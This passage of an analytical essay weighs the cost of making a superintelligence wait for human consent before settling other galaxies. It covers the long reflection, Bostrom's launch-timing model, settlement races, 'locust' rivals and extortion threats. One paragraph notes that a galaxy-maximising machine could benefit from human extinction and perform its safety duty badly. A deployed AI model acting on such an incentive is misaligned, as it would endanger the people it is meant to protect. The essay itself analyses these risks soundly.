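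Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. Likewise, how much is lost by delay depends on whether it also postpones that end. A civilisation that lives on a fixed store of fuel and starts a thousand years late can also finish a thousand years late, losing only the galaxies that have moved out of reach in the meantime.

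### One refusal is enough

A wait loses much of the achievable good if it never ends, and if the superintelligence needs everyone's consent, one person can make the wait endless. Suppose that one person in a billion would refuse for life (an invented and very optimistic figure). A population of eight billion would have about eight refusers at any time, and the chance of having none would be e^-8, or about one in 3,000. About 130 million people are born each year, so a new refuser would arrive every eight years or so. The number of refusers would fall to zero by chance about once in 23,000 years, and a wait of that length would lose only five parts in a million of the achievable good.

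If refusers were ten times as common, the average wait would be about 10^34 years, and every galaxy outside the Local Group would have moved out of reach long before it ended. If the machine's medicine kept people alive indefinitely, a single lifelong refuser would make the wait endless.

People who refuse may have serious reasons. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford discusses Daniel Deudney's argument that expansion into space poses unacceptable existential risks, including wars between planets and totalitarian government. Crawford thinks stronger international institutions could reduce these risks, but anyone Deudney persuades has a considered reason to refuse every time the question comes up.

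A majority vote is much safer. If humanity voted once a century and each vote had a 1% chance of passing, the average wait would be 10,000 years, which loses two parts in a million. With a one in a million chance per vote, the average wait would be 100 million years and the loss about 2%. So a slow decision loses little if the chance of a yes doesn't shrink. But if that chance started at 10% and halved every century because people grew used to space being empty, there would be an 81% chance that no vote ever passed.

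A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes two ways that postponement could become endless. In the first, people decide "not today" each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. The second can happen even if everyone is consistent, because the people in charge may always be healthy enough to gain from waiting a few decades, and by the time those decades have passed, others in the same position have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but he worries about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion. If a superintelligence controls every departure from Earth, there is no competitor to end the wait.

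### Risk during the wait

Even if humanity would eventually agree, a catastrophe during the wait could destroy nearly all the achievable good. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The remaining 63% chance of losing everything far outweighs the one part in five million lost as galaxies move out of reach. To keep the total risk over 1,000 years to 1%, people would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 100,000.

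The risk depends on what the machine may do in the meantime. If the rule only keeps it away from other stars, it can still deflect asteroids, stop epidemics and watch for rival machines, and the yearly risk might be tiny. If the rule keeps it idle until people agree, they face the risks of the wait without its help. A few settlements elsewhere would also reduce the danger, but the wait keeps everyone in one place. Ord compares a civilisation spread over many worlds to a species, which can survive the deaths of its members.

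The rule also has to state what happens if nobody is left to ask. If the machine must then leave the galaxies alone forever, human extinction would also destroy all of their potential value. If extinction instead frees the machine to use the galaxies, a machine that aims for the most good would benefit from extinction, and only its other rules would keep it from letting that happen. A duty to keep people safe would remove part of this problem, but the machine would still have a reason to perform that duty badly.

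A delay can be worth its risk if people use it to make a better choice. Suppose that waiting carries a total risk of 1%, and that without it the future would be 10% as good as the best feasible one, a figure near the top of the range MacAskill expects. Waiting is then worth the risk if it raises that figure to a little over 10.1%.

### The long reflection

Several philosophers have proposed waiting for that reason. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first bring existential risk down to a low and stable level, then take time to work out what is worth wanting, and only afterwards set about achieving it. He calls the second phase the Long Reflection and suggests it could last for centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA (2020) quotes in *Quotes about the long reflection*, mentions "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and MacAskill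 has suggested perhaps a million. By Ord's figures, waiting even a million years would lose only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies.

The post *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that humanity should think before it settles the galaxy. Humans might have spread slavery if they had settled it a few hundred years ago, or segregation if they had done so sixty years ago, and they might spread factory farming if they did so today. An honest mistake about moral theory could also lose almost all of the achievable value, for example if only pleasure matters and people fill the cosmos with satisfied desires instead. The post argues that reflection need not take long, because AI might soon make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

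The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that the plan is dangerous. He thinks irreversible change is ordinary, because many small, local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. To prevent such changes for centuries, a government would need far more control than it would need to stop a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world in which everyone discusses values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement took a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it. Hanson quotes a similar worry from Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

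Ord prefers the fewest binding international rules that would stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, rather than a world government of the kind Hanson describes. The consent rule might need even less, since a superintelligence could guard the way out of the Solar System while people on Earth lived and changed as they liked. That would address much of Hanson's complaint about control, but it would give up part of the purpose of the reflection, because the people who finally voted would have values formed by centuries of unplanned change, and those values might be no better than present ones.

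Part of the disagreement is about whose values should count. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum post, argues that Hanson doesn't want to steer the distant future by anything like present human values, so a pause meant to improve the steering would do little for him. His point about the veto doesn't depend on this, because people who want to reflect have as much reason as he does to fear a reflection that never ends.

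The EA Forum's overview page *Long reflection* reports another objection, that the phase of reducing existential risk may not separate cleanly from the phase of reflection. Measures that reduce the risk, such as a permanent treaty or a powerful guardian, can close off options that the reflection was supposed to keep open. A machine that waits for consent already has some decisions of this kind built in, including whether digital minds have a vote.

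### People who can't wait

The losses discussed so far are losses to the universe. On a person-affecting view, nothing is lost if happy people never exist, and the harm of waiting is instead that people die in the meantime.

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes this view for the decision to launch a superintelligence at all. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful launch to end most of those deaths. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that with the medicine a superintelligence could develop, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

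(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

Launching now or never are not the only options, since safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom lets the risk p fall at a steady rate r, so that it is p × e^(−rt) after t years. People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Life expectancy is then highest with a wait of

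t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or no wait if this is negative. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months. The table shows some of the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends. The second figure in each cell applies a 3% yearly discount to future years of life.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 0.1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
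|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none; none | 8 months; 2.6 years | 1.3 years; 1.3 years |
| 50% | none; 142 years | 9.4 years; 11.3 years | 1.7 years; 1.7 years |
| 99% | 58 years; 825 years | 15.9 years; 17.8 years | 2 years; 2 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. They are usually also short when safety barely improves, because waiting gains little. Discounting lengthens the waits in this table because it reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch is also much better than life before it, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch.

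In a more detailed version, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He adds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would mean a shorter wait.

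Under the same model, someone who cares only about how many galaxies get used should wait much longer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about 175 years, compared with eight months on the person-affecting view, because until then each extra year of safety work is worth more than the galaxies it loses. Adding a 0.1% yearly chance of an unrelated catastrophe cuts the wait to about 29 years. Binder works out a trade-off of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily accepting a launch risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

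Bostrom left this impersonal analysis out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In comments on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that it is the view he endorses all things considered. In *Full speed ahead* (2026), Häggström, who objected to the Milky Way preserve, calls the paper's support for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

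Deaths during the wait count heavily against waiting only if the superintelligence must also wait to help people. If it already exists and is allowed to practise medicine on Earth, a thousand-year debate about distant galaxies need not cause any deaths. Existing people would lose only what the galaxies could have added to their own lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that this loss might still be large, since more resources could allow far longer lives and larger minds, and it isn't clear that these benefits level off.

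Discounting changes the cosmic calculation even more. At 3% a year, anything a century away counts for 5% of its full value, so a hundred-year delay would lose 95% of the achievable good. But at that rate hardly any of the achievable good is in other galaxies, because they are typically millions of light years apart and would be worth practically nothing by the time a ship arrived. Someone who discounts this steeply therefore has a strong reason to object to the delay, but it is the loss of what the machine could have done near home within a few decades and has almost nothing to do with the 20 billion galaxies.

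### Starting before the answer

An obvious remedy is to let the machine go ahead after 10,000 years unless people vote against it. A wait that ends on time then loses at most two parts in a million. Bostrom's comparison of ways to pause AI development suggests that the rule must include this deadline from the start. He notes that a pause by the leading developer alone ends once a competitor catches up, whereas a binding international ban has no such limit, and he thinks a ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. The consent rule resembles the ban because it also has no built-in end. People could still keep voting to postpone the deadline, so each extension might need a larger majority than the one before.

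A deadline treats silence as consent, which some people will resent. Most of them couldn't claim that the machine harms them by settling an empty galaxy they will never see. Someone who fears that settlers will come back and attack has a stronger objection. The machine could address that fear by settling only galaxies too far away for anything to return, and leaving the nearer eighth of the galaxies it can reach alone until the people who fear an attack agreed.

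Each refusal could instead apply only to the refuser's own share of the galaxies. If 1% of people say no, the machine leaves 1% of the galaxies empty, and L is about 1% instead of nearly 100%. Refusers could also sell their shares through moral trade. This arrangement suits people who want nothing to do with settlement themselves, but not people like Deudney, who think any settlement endangers everyone.

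The machine could also launch probes at once and let people decide later what the probes may do. Andrew Kao suggests something similar for human travellers, who could reflect during the thousands or even billions of years they would spend in transit. If they concluded that settling space was wrong, they could turn back or, at worst, destroy themselves. Turning back is possible only within the nearest eighth of the reachable galaxies, so most travellers who changed their minds would have to either destroy themselves or arrive and leave everything as they found it.

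The benefit of launching probes early depends on their speed. A probe that leaves today at almost the speed of light can reach galaxies that will be out of reach in a thousand years. But a message sent from Earth in a thousand years can never reach those galaxies, because even light leaving then would not arrive. The probes there would have to follow instructions written before anyone had voted. If the probes were instructed to do nothing, the early launch would have saved no value.

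Slower probes would leave humanity much more time to decide. At half the speed of light, they could reach only galaxies within half of light's range, and a message announcing the decision could still get to all of them if it were sent ten billion years from now. Keeping the probes at home during a billion-year debate would put about 20% of those galaxies out of reach, while sending them now to wait at their destinations would lose none. But people would have to trust machines billions of light years away to do nothing until the message came, and nobody could stop a probe that began early.

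An early launch also needs consent, or at least a narrower rule under which travelling and waiting don't count as using the cosmos. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if separate groups rush to settle space without common rules, it could be much harder to agree on a period of reflection afterwards. Probes under a single set of instructions would avoid that problem, but they would give whoever wrote the instructions a head start in every galaxy. People who opposed settlement would therefore have good reason to fight over the first launch as hard as over the final decision.

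## Rivals and threats

If nobody else wants the other galaxies, a superintelligence that waits a thousand years for permission loses only those that move out of reach in the meantime. But if a rival leaves Earth a day earlier at the same speed, it reaches every galaxy a day earlier. If the first to arrive keeps what it finds, the superintelligence loses every galaxy by waiting that one day.

The share of achievable good lost, L, then depends on what the rival does with the galaxies. If it fills them with minds as happy as those the superintelligence would have created, L is close to 0. If it does nothing worthwhile with them, L is close to 1, and if it creates a great deal of suffering, L can exceed 1.

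### Keeping what you reach first

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that whoever settles a star system first may be able to hold it indefinitely, if defending a system is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders such an advantage, but new weapons always ended it. A civilisation that had already discovered every possible technology would face no new weapons. Settlers could still sell stars or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on who settled them first.

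Physics seems to favour the defender. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that settlers about to lose a system could convert its matter into energy and let the energy escape, leaving the invader with fewer resources than the invasion used. This deters anyone who wants only resources. Invaders also have to brake, and by Sandberg's formula a ship travelling at 0.99 of light speed must set out with 14 times the mass it delivers, even with a perfect engine. Distance also helps, because an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and nothing it launches can arrive in less than another 2.5 million. Habitats that kept changing course at random would be very hard to hit.

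In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is surprised by how confident people are that defence will beat offence in space. One commenter on the talk puts the chance of this at about 80%. The commenter lists a race to launch probes as a separate danger. Easy defence would make it worse, because it protects whoever arrives first.

### A ten-year head start

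Suppose that two settlers leave the same place for a star at distance r. The slower one travels at speed v1 and arrives after r/v1 years. The faster one travels at v2 but leaves t years later, so it arrives after t + r/v2 years. The slower settler gets there first only if

r < t·v1·v2 / (v2 − v1).

If the slower settler travels at 0.98 of light speed with a ten-year head start, and the faster one travels at 0.99 (all figures chosen for illustration), the faster settler overtakes at a distance r of 10 × 0.9702 / 0.01, or about 970 light-years. A sphere of that radius is only a tiny part of the Milky Way. Sandberg puts the limit of what anyone can reach at 4.71 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years, and the faster settler takes everything from 970 light-years out to that limit.

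The next table keeps the ten-year head start and the faster ship's speed of 0.99, and varies how much slower the first ship is.

| Difference in speed, as a share of light speed | Slower settler arrives first out to | Share of the reachable volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 970 light-years | 2.5 × 10^-22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,800 light-years | 2.6 × 10^-19 |
| 1 in a million | 9.8 million light-years | 2.6 × 10^-10 |
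| 1 in a billion | 9.8 billion light-years | 26% |

At 0.98 of light speed, the slower settler would need a head start of about 160 million years to claim everything.

The same formula can justify waiting. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, ships make up for a one-year delay if waiting makes them faster by one part in a billion. Rivals who understand this may all wait until their technology stops improving. The richest then has the advantage, so a weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret.

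### Which protections slow a settler down

In Sandberg's model, a civilisation makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The probes' highest possible speed, as a share of light speed, is √(1 − f²). Reaching 98% of light speed requires f to be about 0.2, and reaching 99% requires about 0.14, so sending the same fleet at the higher speed takes about 41% more matter.

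This gives a rough way to estimate how much each protection would slow the probes. A rule that used up 1% of the launch resources, or added 1% to every probe's mass by requiring it to carry a guardian, would cut their speed from 0.99 to about 0.9898 of the speed of light. A ten-year head start would then keep them ahead of a faster rival for only 48,000 light-years, about half the width of the Milky Way. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would slow them far less, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. If that were the only handicap, a four-month head start would be more than enough to keep them ahead throughout the reachable universe.

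Rules about what settlers do on arrival need not slow them down. A wish to leave humans alone or a ban on mistreating digital minds adds no mass to a probe, so the probe can fly just as fast.

The Milky Way preserve is a bigger handicap against a rival. Sandberg finds that settlers do well to take nearby resources first, at a lower speed, and use them to launch faster ships to distant places. A rival could do this with the whole Milky Way, but a superintelligence that had promised the galaxy to humans could not. If the rival spent 100,000 years gathering resources, it would still reach the most distant galaxies sooner than if it had left at once, provided the resources raised its speed by more than about six millionths of the speed of light.

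A speed limit shared by both sides would remove this problem. Interstellar gas heats fast probes. According to Sandberg, a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster. Once both sides are travelling at the highest speed a probe can survive, extra resources no longer help. Forethought estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output, so a settler might easily have enough energy for both the fleet and generous protection for people.

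If a consent rule kept one settler at home for ten years, a rival traveling at the same speed would reach every galaxy first. Sending slow probes to give people longer to decide would fail too, because a probe at half the speed of light with a ten-year head start beats a rival at 0.99 of light speed only within about ten light-years.

### Settlers who only want more

Carlsmith considers rivals whose values help them win. In his extreme case, "locusts" want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, for its own sake. Locusts might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted the galaxy for anything else would do that, but a 1% speed advantage is enough to win nearly everything.

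Carlsmith also lists milder handicaps. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal, or to use methods that involve suffering or tyranny. They may stop to reflect, spend resources to keep their values from drifting, or have to protect "the frail biological humans". He distinguishes all this from ordinary arms races, which everyone involved would rather avoid and could in principle agree to end. Locusts don't mind the waste, so it's hard to offer them anything in return for stopping.

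He doubts that a locust cosmos would be completely worthless, because building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness may come with intelligence. But he finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would end very badly, so he thinks the best futures probably require limits on it.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) shows how ordinary settlers could develop into something like locusts. His colonists land on a star, grow, and launch "seeds" towards other stars. The first seed to land keeps the star, because it's hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against ships travelling at a large fraction of light speed. Suppose each frontier colony left two successors. Some colonies could then launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still leave descendants, who would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would go on until each frontier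 colony left only one successor on average and had given up everything it could have used to spread faster, since a colony that stopped to build a happy society would fall behind.

The result depends on colonies having varied values, making their own decisions and competing for long enough. Sandberg notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. Probes that fly straight to distant galaxies go through few generations, so their values have less chance to change. In Hanson's model, many seeds die on the way and the poorest stars aren't worth landing on, so some stars stay unclaimed and slower settlers might get them. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

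### Copying the winner

Agents with good values can often do whatever their rivals do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which race for galaxies in the same way and differ only in what they build at the end.

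Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in other arguments. He grants in his post that an AI that cares more than people do about the distant future might gain "a one-time advantage". A commenter, Wei Dai, replied that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. This reply is very strong if first settlers can keep their stars, because the galaxies can be claimed only once. Wei Dai also argued that an AI that respects its users' wishes will respect their mistakes, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

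For a superintelligence that protects humanity, copying works as long as the winning strategy doesn't involve harming people or leaving before they agree.

Binding agreements might help where copying fails. MacAskill describes how two countries could make a treaty last indefinitely by giving every military and police AI in both countries the goal of upholding it, and by letting each side inspect the other's systems. This would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work than anyone has now. The treaty could set a common launch date and divide up the galaxies. If the delay in settlement that Forethought recommends bound everyone, the only loss from waiting would again be the few galaxies that become unreachable each year.

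A rival that expects to win nearly everything has little reason to offer much, but it could easily be generous to humans. By the sliver argument, it would give up almost nothing by sparing the Milky Way, provided it didn't need the galaxy's resources for the race. A treaty with such a rival could therefore keep everyone safe while nearly all the achievable good was lost, because the rival would decide what to do with the other 20 billion galaxies.

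The contest may also end before anyone leaves the Solar System. A country or company that captured the Sun's output would have about a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, and Forethought warns that this could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that the first to start surrounding the Sun with energy collectors would probably gain a decisive advantage, perhaps within 10 to 35 years. If industry in space doubled every year (an invented rate), a competitor that began a year late would always be half the leader's size. The winner could then control every departure from the Solar System, which would replace the race for the stars with the problem of enforcing rules within one civilisation. A consent rule that applied only to other stars wouldn't hold a superintelligence back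 in this contest, but one that kept it on Earth might decide the outcome.

### Rivals that start elsewhere

Alien civilisations are less dangerous than rivals from Earth to a slow or late settler, because they start far away. Suppose aliens a billion light-years away set out now at the same speed as a superintelligence from Earth. If the superintelligence leaves a thousand years late, the border between them moves about 500 light-years towards Earth at its nearest point, and the superintelligence loses roughly a millionth of its territory. If it leaves on time but travels at 0.98 of light speed against the aliens' 0.99, it loses about a tenth. Against a rival from Earth, it could lose nearly all its territory by being that late or that slow.

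Hanson and three co-authors argued in 2021 that humans have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. One possible explanation is that fast-expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", will eventually fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. Carlsmith finds this reasoning "very fancy" and guesses that life is so rare that there may be nobody else within reach. He accepts that if there are mature civilisations that expand like locusts, a restrained civilisation would lose to them or be drawn into wasteful arms races. This matters less if defence is easy, since the restrained civilisation could at least keep what it had already settled.

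Aliens could also reduce the loss from a rule that keeps the superintelligence at home. MacAskill estimates a chance of about 50% that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if all life on Earth died out. By the same reasoning, aliens might settle galaxies that the superintelligence left empty. If they achieved half of the possible good there (an invented figure), the expected loss would be about 75% instead of nearly 100%.

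### Threats against people

A rival that can endanger people could take galaxies from a superintelligence that protects them, even without winning a race. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit herself to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not he agrees, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that little public writing exists on threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely.

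A superintelligence that must protect humanity is in Bob's position, and how much it would give up under threat depends on how the rule is written. If the rule only forbids it to harm people, it may refuse the demand, because the threatener would be doing the harm. If it values the human galaxy no more than a galaxy put to its best use, it would give up at most one galaxy to save it. But if keeping people safe takes priority over everything else, it would give up all 20 billion galaxies even if the threat had only a one in a million chance of being real, so L could be close to 1 although nobody had been hurt.

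Even if defence is generally easy, people may be hard to protect, because they are much easier to hit than machines that can scatter. The Earth's path is predictable for millions of years, so even a distant attacker would know roughly where to aim. People could be safer in habitats that kept changing course, but many would presumably rather stay on a planet.

The usual answer to extortion is never to give in, as some governments refuse to pay ransoms. If every possible threatener knows that the superintelligence won't give in, none of them gains anything by threatening it. But a superintelligence with an absolute duty to keep people safe can't credibly adopt this policy, because its duty would require it to give in to a real threat. It needs permission to refuse, which means accepting that someone may occasionally carry out a threat. I think that permission would make people safer, since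 a protector known to give in would attract far more threats.

Even if threats are rarely carried out, they could matter a great deal on some moral views. Let e be the share of all resources spent carrying out threats, and suppose each unit of those resources does w times as much harm as the good it could have done. The fractional loss, L, is e(1 + w). If e is one in a thousand, again a made-up figure, L is 0.2% when w is 1, about 10% when w is 100, and just over 100% when w is 1,000.

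MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why w might be large. A moral view may give extra weight to suffering. Some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them. And if a view scores good and bad separately and caps only the good, even a star's worth of misery can cancel almost all the good. They conclude that on such views a mostly-great future is unlikely if carrying out threats uses even a small but meaningful fraction of resources. If it uses a large fraction, most value could be lost even on views that weigh good and bad evenly.

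Threats can also reduce the good that is achieved, even when nobody carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are willing. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. They still think it is worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

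Only part of this loss results from protecting humanity. Rivals could also pressure a superintelligence that had no special concern for humans, for example by threatening to create minds that suffer, so L should include only the extra threats and concessions that the guarantee to humans causes. Rivals must also be within range of the people they threaten, which rules out those based in the farther seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies.
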